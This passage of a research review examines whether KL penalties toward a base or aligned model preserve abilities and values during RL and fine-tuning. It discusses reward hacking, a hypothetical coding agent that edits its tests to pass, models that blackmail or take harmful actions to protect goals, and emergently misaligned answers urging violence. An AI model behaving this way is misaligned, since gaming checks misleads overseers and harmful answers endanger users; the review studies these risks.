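Some recovery was to be expected, because with a threshold of zero the RL model would choose every token on which the two models differed, and the text would be the RL model's own. With a threshold above zero, the remaining small differences could still add up. *Sparse but Critical* gives a bound for a version of the procedure that uses KL for the threshold. The KL between the joint writing and the RL model's writing is at most the threshold times the average number of positions left to the base model. A threshold of 0.03 nats over 900 such positions would allow 27 nats, which is far too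 much to guarantee the same accuracy. The experiment therefore adds to the bound by showing that the many small differences hardly mattered for accuracy.

The corresponding result from Akgül and colleagues is less informative than it looks, because their method guaranteed it. Both models always chose the most probable token, and the researchers inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. The output was therefore the trained model's own text, with exactly the same accuracy. Their control is more useful. When they inserted random alternatives from the base model's top twenty tokens, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. A random pick from twenty is often a poor choice, however, so a stricter control would have used only the base model's second or third choice.

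Nobody ran a similar control for the reverse experiment. On AIME 2025, inserting the base model's tokens lowered SimpleRL's accuracy below the base model's own, so some of the drop may come from switching between models mid-solution, not only from undoing what RL had taught.

### What the base model could have written

Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same top token and only the probabilities differed. The base model had given the trained model's top token a probability below 1% in almost no cases for SimpleRL and about 5% for DAPO.

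This supports the view that staying close to the base model restrains training. If RL mostly selects from steps the base model already gave a reasonable probability, it is less likely to discover the equivalent of blowing up the building to rescue the grandmother. DAPO stayed this close even without a KL penalty. But Meng and colleagues point out that the rare cases where RL raises the probability of unlikely words may be important, and DAPO, which did this more often, achieved the better results.

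A long plan can also consist entirely of steps that are plausible for the base model and still be one that it would almost never follow. Suppose the base model would have given each of the 38 changed words in a SimpleRL solution a probability of 30%. The chance of it choosing all 38 would be about one in 10²⁰. Making each of those choices certain would add 1.2 nats of divergence from the base model, or 46 nats for the solution, but the average over a thousand tokens would be less than 0.05 nats. The base model can still solve some problems by other routes, as its 8% accuracy shows.

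The share of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the results have changed. Llama-2-7B-chat disagreed with its base model on 22% of tokens, many of them greetings or links between sentences. With reinforcement learning, changing 13 tokens per solution more than doubled accuracy on AIME 2025. In the control by Akgül and colleagues, putting random tokens in the same kind of positions brought no improvement.

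*Ignore the KL Penalty!* proposes relaxing the KL penalty on critical tokens. In experiments with a small model on arithmetic, a few such tokens had a dramatic effect on the outcome, and weakening the penalty on them made RL more efficient. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, strengthening the penalty on their safety tokens. If developers relax the penalty where choices matter most, a low total KL is less reassuring, because the penalty then mainly restrains tokens that matter less.

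### Measuring where an agent ends up

The same difficulty also occurs in systems that control vehicles and machines. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, give the example of a car driving beside a cliff. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn hardly changes the distribution of steering actions, but it can send the car off the cliff.

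Suppose a careful driver has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal turn at each of a thousand decisions, and a new driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The new driver's KL divergence from the careful one is only 0.006 nats at each decision before a crash, but the new driver crashes on 63% of trips, compared with 0.1% for the careful driver. The divergence adds up to 3.7 nats over the trip, so the total is a better warning sign than the average, though a harmless change of route could produce a total just as large.

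Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure drift in the states an agent reaches. They use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the agent spends in each state taking each action. In the example, and ignoring that discount, the new car spends about 37% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, compared with 0.05% for the careful one. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, they show that

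$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{safe}})|\le\sum_{s,a}|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}(s,a)|$$

where *J* is the average reward, μ is the occupancy measure, *s* is a state and *a* an action. If the occupancy measures differ by 0.1 in total, the average reward can differ by at most 0.1. This holds even for a true reward that the designers never managed to write down. Average drift in actions gives no comparable guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small drift in actions loses almost all of the reward, while the best policy requires an arbitrarily large one.

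They tested this with agents that optimised a flawed stand-in for the true reward. In a traffic simulator, for example, the stand-in was average speed, and agents without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could drive freely. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). "Actions" means a KL penalty on the action distribution, and "states" means a KL penalty on the occupancy measure.

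| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Actions | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. They differed most clearly on the insulin task, where the flawed reward favoured saving money on insulin and a policy that gave only slightly less at each step could take patients far outside the healthy glucose range. The action penalty did not improve on the starting policy, while the state penalty improved the true reward by about a third. The difference was small in traffic control. With the state penalty, replacing KL with a divergence that punishes large ratios more heavily gave even better results, including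 9.17 on the tomato task.

These are the median results of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Choosing that strength requires knowing the true reward, which developers usually don't know. The method that penalizes drift in states also has to estimate that drift with a second network, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. It needs a safe starting policy too, so it depends on a good reference just as the ordinary KL penalty does.

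Laidlaw and colleagues treat drift in actions and drift in states as equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the reply is the whole episode. They expect the two to differ once language models hold longer conversations or use tools. For a coding agent, the states would include the files and databases it leaves behind, so deleting a database would change every later state, however few tokens the command took. Measuring drift in states might still miss a leaked password if the agent's own files stayed the same, so the measure's usefulness depends on what the description of the state includes. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a language model that used tools.

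### From accuracy to goals

No published experiment appears to have swapped tokens between a language model and its RL-trained version and measured honesty, values or misaligned behaviour. So the idea that a few changed tokens could account for a new goal, as they do for a gain in accuracy, is an inference.

*Nudging* provides the closest evidence on refusals. The small chat model supplied only about 10% of the words in most tests, yet the large base model's answers to dangerous requests became much safer, according to GPT-4o's grades. The researchers say they have not thoroughly tested whether the method handles wider questions of human values. They also warn that someone could use the same method with a small model trained to write harmful content.

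A single token can also determine what a model does next. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model first wrote one token to choose between a harmful option and a refusal, then acted by calling one of two tools. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time when researchers inserted the harmful choice, and about 3% of the time when they inserted the refusal. But the inserted token states the decision outright, unlike "however" or "wait", and the experiment doesn't compare a model before and after training. *Thought Branches* (2025) also studies each model separately, repeatedly resampling sentences in the reasoning of four models that resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

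Other researchers have swapped parts of the network instead of tokens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) with the original model's outputs made misaligned answers much rarer. Replacing those of random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. A small part of the network can therefore contribute a lot to misbehaviour, but the result doesn't show how many words in the output have to change.

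Evidence also suggests that rewarding only accuracy can change other behavior. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used RL to teach two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models had seen different text at the end of pretraining, and the reward depended only on the arithmetic. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but one model's refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points and the other's by 6. This difference was not visible in the accuracy curves.

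In a swapping experiment on values, the instruction-tuned model would be a better source of replacement words than the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that, for one question, the base model and a model with emergent misalignment both gave a harmful answer a much higher probability than the instruction-tuned model did. Inserting the base model's words into the misaligned model's text might therefore change little, because the base model would have written something similar.

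For the coding agent that edits its tests, the experimenter could insert words from the assistant it started as, wherever the two diverge, and count how often the tests stay intact. The experimenter could then stop after a few insertions and let the agent continue alone. If it still reached a passing mark, that would suggest a goal and not just a habit. The mathematics models were poor at recovering a correct answer. Even when the RL model finished the solution by itself, its accuracy fell steadily as the number of base tokens it had to continue from increased.

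## Whether a small KL predicts what a model retains

The strongest evidence that staying close to the base model preserves something comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL between a fine-tuned model and its base model predicts how much earlier ability the fine-tuned model loses. The KL only has to be measured on the new task, and the prediction worked for both RL and SFT.

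### Learning a new task and keeping the old ones

The language experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which the researchers call the base model although it was already an assistant. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. They trained some copies with SFT on example answers, using answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and others with RLVR without a KL penalty. They varied the learning rate and other settings because a model that trains harder usually learns more and forgets more. They then tested the copies on six older benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, following instructions, programming and avoiding popular misconceptions.

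At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL copies had kept more of their earlier abilities than the SFT copies. Their scores on older benchmarks barely fell as they improved at the new task, while SFT gained accuracy at the expense of earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The same thing happened with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. After learning in simulation to pick up a can, the RL versions were better than the SFT versions at opening and closing drawers, an older skill.

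For the language models, a quadratic function of KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues used the forward KL, which averages over the starting model's outputs and so is large when the trained model rarely produces outputs that the starting model often gave. They report no such fit for the robot experiment, so it supports the claim that RL forgets less, but not the claim that KL explains why.

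They examined the relation more closely in a small three-layer image classifier. They first trained it to name items of clothing and to answer a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct answers to a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothing. Many policies are perfect at the digit task, but some are much further from the starting model than others. One SFT version learned to answer 0 to every even digit and 1 to every odd one, whereas RL allowed the model to keep its existing mixture of answers.

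Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting plotted against KL followed a single curve, with an R² of 0.96. Averaging the KL over the new model's outputs instead gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in internal activations reached about 0.5.

The researchers also ran a more direct test with the classifier. For each image, they calculated which mixture of correct answers was closest to the starting model, then trained a copy on that mixture by SFT. It forgot even less than the RL copies. Another copy, trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model, matched that model on both tasks. Forgetting depended more on the model's final behavior on the new task than on the training algorithm.

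### Why RL tends to stay close

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller drift. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. The methods that trained on the model's own outputs reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL.

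Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Sampling a model's answers and discarding the wrong ones produces a policy that is always right, and of all such policies it has the smallest KL from the original. If the original is right 20% of the time, that KL is ln 5, or 1.6 nats. RL with a reward of 0 or 1 does something similar in small steps, raising the probability of correct answers that the model already gives. They prove that this process converges to the nearest perfect policy if the set of policies the model can represent has a certain convex shape. They concede that a neural network's set generally doesn't, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run.

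The policy that solves a task while staying closest to the base model may not have the best values. Suppose the coding agent repairs the program in 10% of its attempts, edits the tests in 2%, and fails in 88%. Discarding the failures gives the nearest policy that never fails. It repairs the program 83% of the time and edits the tests 17% of the time, at a KL of 2.12 nats from the base model. A policy that always repairs the program is further away, at 2.30 nats. The nearest policy keeps the base model's ratio of repairs to test edits, so it edits the tests about eight times as often as the base model does.

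### Replications and exceptions

Other researchers soon confirmed that models forget less after RL than after SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen assistants of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 36.4 percentage points on the other tests when it learned the puzzles by SFT, and lost nothing when it learned them by RL.

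The relation with KL was much weaker in this study. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. One version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points, while another had a KL of 47.8 and lost 6.2. These two had learned different tasks, and pooling tasks probably weakens the correlation. The researchers also estimated each KL from only 100 examples. But even within a single task, the model with the larger KL sometimes forgot less, as happened with the copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on general knowledge by SFT.

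Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. A single batch of answers written by the original model wasn't enough. These results fit the account in *RL's Razor*, where RL stayed close to the base model without a penalty, but they give little evidence that the penalty itself helps.

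Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they often used old datasets that may have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. RL with GRPO forgot less than SFT, but still a good deal. Average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence with GRPO, and from 62.8% to 40.3% with SFT.

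They attribute this to developers measuring KL on the wrong prompts. Pinsker's inequality limits the loss on earlier tasks only if the KL is measured on those tasks, so a KL measured on the new task is informative only if the tasks are similar. Adding the usual penalty, which uses the new task's prompts, raised this model's final accuracy to 52.2% but brought no consistent gain across three model sizes. A method that instead limited further changes to the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks kept the KL on those tasks low, and accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues had measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a model could already do.

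Even the KL on older tasks can fail to predict what a model retains. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT and then continued with RL. On the older benchmarks, the model had a larger KL from the original after RL than after SFT alone, yet it had kept more of its earlier ability. This result concerns one model, and it doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because the two studies measured KL on different prompts. It is also consistent with the bound used by Luo and colleagues, which limits the possible loss but doesn't imply that a larger KL always brings a larger loss.

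Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL preserves circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task. The original model relied on 297 attention heads. About 68% of them remained in use after RL, compared with 52% after SFT alone. But they identified these heads using chemistry questions, so the result does not show that the components behind the older abilities survived.

The source of the training answers also matters. *RL's Razor* predicts that SFT will do little damage if its example answers resemble what the model would have written. Consistent with this, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the RL models on a test of difficult science questions.

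*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists other influences on forgetting, including model capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning. It argues that a large enough model should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. If so, the close relation between KL and forgetting in the three-layer classifier may be partly due to that network's small capacity. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off under SFT in Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, they acknowledge that the behaviour of frontier models is unknown and that they cannot explain why a larger KL on a new task damages old abilities.

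Two theoretical papers use the idea without testing it in language models. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two bell curves. In this model, SFT on only new data drives the weight of the old curve to zero, whereas RL with a KL term barely disturbs the old curve. The RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, however, so much of the preservation is built into the setup. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL and forgetting and derives further results from it.

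### From abilities to safety

The retention tests in *RL's Razor* measured almost nothing that could count as a value. The closest was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, but a model can fail it through ignorance or indifference to the truth. Chen, Razin and colleagues included safety benchmarks, but their measure of forgetting averages the safety results with those from mathematics and other benchmarks.

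In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) plotted safety against KL. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Safety scores fell as per-token KL from the safety-trained model rose, though they fell less in the larger models. This plot is the closest counterpart to the forgetting curve that measures something like a value.

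The helpfulness score fell too, nearly collapsing at around 0.3 nats per token, so the decline in safety may be part of general damage to the model. A drift of 0.3 nats per token is also 30 nats over a hundred tokens, far more than the drift recorded in the VibeThinker-3B run. A decline over that range is weak evidence about whether a small KL is safe.

Sabbaghi and colleagues used the result to design training that withstands later changes. They look for a policy such that every policy within a given KL of it also earns a high reward, which in practice means penalising the responses with the lowest reward. This helps because a given drift can do less damage when the reference model behaves more consistently. By the two-outcome formula, a whole-response KL of 0.01 nats allows a model that is safe 80% of the time to fall to 74%, but a model that is safe 99% of the time can only fall to about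 97%. In their experiments, models trained this way kept their refusals better after ordinary fine-tuning.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether RLVR on mathematics or code makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. They tested several Qwen2.5 models on five sets of such requests, before and after training. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The SFT models were two public releases from other groups, trained on different data, so the size of the gap doesn't come from the training method alone.

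The average for RLVR also combines larger changes in both directions, so a mean change near zero does not imply that each model kept its earlier behaviour. On the largest set, which has 1,000 requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for a 32B assistant and fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for a 7B mathematics model.

Cho and colleagues explain the stable safety rate by analysing the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. This policy reweights the starting model's responses according to their reward, which leaves the safety rate unchanged if correct and incorrect responses are equally safe. Otherwise, the change depends on the covariance between safety and the reweighting factor. The assumption of equal safety is plausible for mathematics problems but fails for a coding agent that can earn its reward by editing the tests.

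The argument also covers only the training prompts, whereas the evaluation used harmful requests. Cho and colleagues did not report the KL of their models, so the experiment can't show whether the models with the smallest KL changed least.

### Where expressed opinions come from

Refusing a dangerous request reflects only one kind of value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models express on contested subjects through SFT and preference training. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers define a model's value on a topic as its average mix of these stances. Under this report's definitions, a stance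 is evidence of a value, but it doesn't show which outcomes the model would favour when it acts.

SFT quickly changed the stances of base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. When one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When another copy was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, its probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The models were absorbing the stance of their training data, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

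Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. On climate change, however, PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20, more than the change Alpaca caused on immigration.

The preference data can explain the small changes in stance without a KL penalty. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or wording, so training on them mostly changed style. SimPO, which has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty, also left most stances roughly unchanged.

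To test the algorithms on data that does contain a contrast, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, PPO moved it by only 0.02. The researchers attributed PPO's stability to its KL penalty and tested this by varying β. A high β kept the stances in place, and a lower β let them drift further.

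This is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can preserve something resembling values, because the researchers varied the penalty's strength and observed how the model's stances changed. But the penalty preserved the opinions of the SFT model, whichever dataset they came from, and those already differed from the base model's. The study also didn't report the KL that resulted from each penalty strength, so its results can't be placed on a forgetting curve. There appears to be no similar curve yet for honesty or moral preference.

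### Checkpoints from one base model

An audit of OLMo 3 gives a better idea of what staying near a raw base model would preserve. OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe.

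The Instruct and Think versions went through SFT, DPO and then RL, with Think trained to reason at length before answering. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RL, each with a different objective. The last column gives the smallest average KL from the base model, on these requests, that could produce each change in the unsafe rate. These values were calculated from the unsafe rates with the two-outcome formula and aren't from the audit.

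| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers | Smallest possible KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 0 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 0.35 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 0.26 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 0.21 |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 0.08 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 0.04 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 0.003 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 0.06 |

A model that matched the base model perfectly would give unsafe answers to 39% of these requests. Becoming as safe as the Instruct version requires a KL of at least 0.35 nats from the base model, while becoming as unsafe as the general RL-Zero version requires as little as 0.06 nats. Tightening a limit on KL from this base model would therefore rule out the safest checkpoint before the most dangerous one.

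Some of the five RL-Zero versions ended up safer than the base model they all started from, and others less safe, so sharing a base model did not determine how they treated harmful requests. Latif and colleagues caution that the checkpoints differ in training data as well as objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one reward. Safety also did not improve steadily with further training. The Instruct version was safest right after SFT, with 3.0% unsafe answers, and DPO raised the rate in both the Instruct and Think branches.

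The audit reports no KL for any of these checkpoints, although the same paper logged one for its VibeThinker-3B run. The values in the table are only lower limits, and the real ones could be many times larger, so the audit can't test whether the checkpoints that moved least kept most of the base model's behaviour. Testing that would require measuring each checkpoint's KL on the same requests. For this base model, high retention would mean that the unsafe answers had survived.

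## Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples with a KL penalty

The OLMo 3 audit compared checkpoints whose developers were trying to make them useful. Researchers studying emergent misalignment have run a harsher test. They fine-tuned a well-behaved assistant on a narrow set of bad examples and checked whether a KL penalty towards the original assistant protected its behaviour elsewhere.

### Insecure code and its side effects

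Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with an unrequested security hole, without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. It did this without being asked for anything harmful, unlike models that lose their refusals after a few steps of harmful fine-tuning, which do what a malicious user asks.

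Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it. Neither produced the same broad change in their tests. The assistant's answers in the educational version were identical to those in the original insecure version, so the code alone can't have caused the change. It depended on what the code implied about an assistant that would give it to an unsuspecting user.

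Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. An AI judge usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues warn that the rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and these cut-offs.

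Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. After "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. The effect replicated in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

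These low numbers apply to insecure code. Training on bad advice can cause misalignment in much smaller models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time but was almost always coherent. The format of the examples also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Across their models and datasets, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format.

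Misalignment also came late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. They tested checkpoints throughout 40 training steps and looked for the last one at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure copy. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of it by step 8, and its alignment scores fell sharply afterwards. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the damage. However, the lack of a significant difference on a few hundred completions doesn't prove that nothing had changed. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, an internal feature linked to misalignment became more active, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test.

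### Anchoring to the aligned assistant

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested what a company could do if it lets customers fine-tune its models but can't easily recognise a harmful dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples each time. One of their defences added a KL penalty to the training loss:

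$$L=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *L*<sub>SFT</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the example answers, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the reference is the original aligned assistant. The KL term compares the two models' next-token predictions on the training examples, whereas the penalty in RL compares them on text generated by the new model.

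The table shows the share of misaligned answers without the penalty and with a penalty of λ = 0.1. "General" refers to open-ended questions outside the training domain, and "own domain" refers to unseen questions of the kind used in training.

| Training data | 7B, general | 7B, own domain | 32B, general | 32B, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% | 4.2% → 0% | 56.7% → 23.2% |
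| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% | 40.8% → 5.8% | 31.3% → 7.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% | 35.4% → 2.5% | 64.3% → 37.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% | 40.8% → 2.9% | 25.3% → 6.3% |

The penalty removed more than 85% of the broad misalignment in every case. It also made the 7B model's general answers more coherent: when the model was trained on insecure code, 19% of its answers were incoherent without the penalty and 0.6% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent across eight combinations of model and data.

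This is good evidence that anchoring can preserve more than style. The anchored model rarely recommended crime or violence in response to the general questions, although these could have prompted such answers and were unlike its training. The KL bounds don't guarantee this result, because the penalty covered only the fine-tuning examples. But limiting the change on medical questions also limited it on questions about boredom or money.

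The penalty reduced misalignment outside the training domain, but at higher values of λ it also reduced the bad behaviour within that domain. For the 7B model trained on medical advice, a λ of 0.03 halved the broad misalignment, to 10.3%, and left bad medical advice as common as without the penalty. A λ of 0.3 eliminated the broad misalignment but also most of the bad medical advice, which fell to 6.6%. At 1.0, the model learned almost nothing from the examples.

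The penalty may work like early stopping, keeping the model from reaching the late phase of training in which misalignment spreads. Or it may specifically discourage broad changes, because a general shift in character alters many predictions in the training answers that the task doesn't require the model to alter. Comparing the penalised model with an unpenalised checkpoint that gives equally bad medical advice would distinguish the two explanations. If the checkpoint behaved equally well on other topics, the penalty would have done nothing more than slow learning.

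### Tasks the reference model would get wrong

A penalty for departing from the reference model also discourages changes that users want. To measure this effect, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, a plus sign means multiplication and a multiplication sign means addition, so (4 + 2) equals 8. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three versions with altered symbols. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance on problems with the usual symbols.

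The penalty hindered learning much less on more realistic tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, from zero to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. In an RL experiment on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β at 0.1, but fell to 61% with β at 1.0.

So the penalty discourages a new rule of arithmetic much as it discourages a new willingness to harm people, because both make the model produce tokens that were unlikely under the reference model. Faroese was also unfamiliar, but the model could still learn it under the penalty, perhaps because the reference model already gave reasonable probability to copying an answer from the passage provided.

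The value of λ gives little idea of how closely the penalty held the new model to the reference. Suppose the loss and the KL are both averaged per token, and the reference gives a target token a probability of one in a thousand. At λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of 97%. By this simple calculation, the penalty should hardly have prevented the model from learning the altered symbols. The actual penalty may have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, for instance if the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the loss. The two tasks may also require conflicting changes to the same weights, which a calculation for one token leaves out. Kaczér and colleagues compare penalty strengths rather than the KL each one produced, so their results don't establish how small a KL would have been enough.

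### Penalising drift on other prompts

A developer who wants the model to learn its new task can instead apply the penalty to prompts where the model's behaviour should not change. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this in *Selective Generalization* while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, which left the model free to change its answers to medical questions. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise, to test whether training can keep a behaviour within its domain.

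Mixing the 300 examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped but interfered with the medical task. Of the seven methods tested, the KL penalty and DPO offered the best trade-offs, although neither eliminated the conflict. The KL penalty probably provides more training signal per example because it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that appears there.

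In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training prompts, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong, including about capital cities and medicine. The researchers tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. A KL penalty on those examples showed promise, but they needed corrective examples about common divisors to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

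The penalty protects best near the prompts on which it is computed. Li and colleagues suggest how to predict where protection is most needed. Before training on the bad examples, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average representation of the training prompts. Answers to closer prompts tended to become more harmful after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could use this distance to choose prompts for the penalty, though nobody appears to have tried it.

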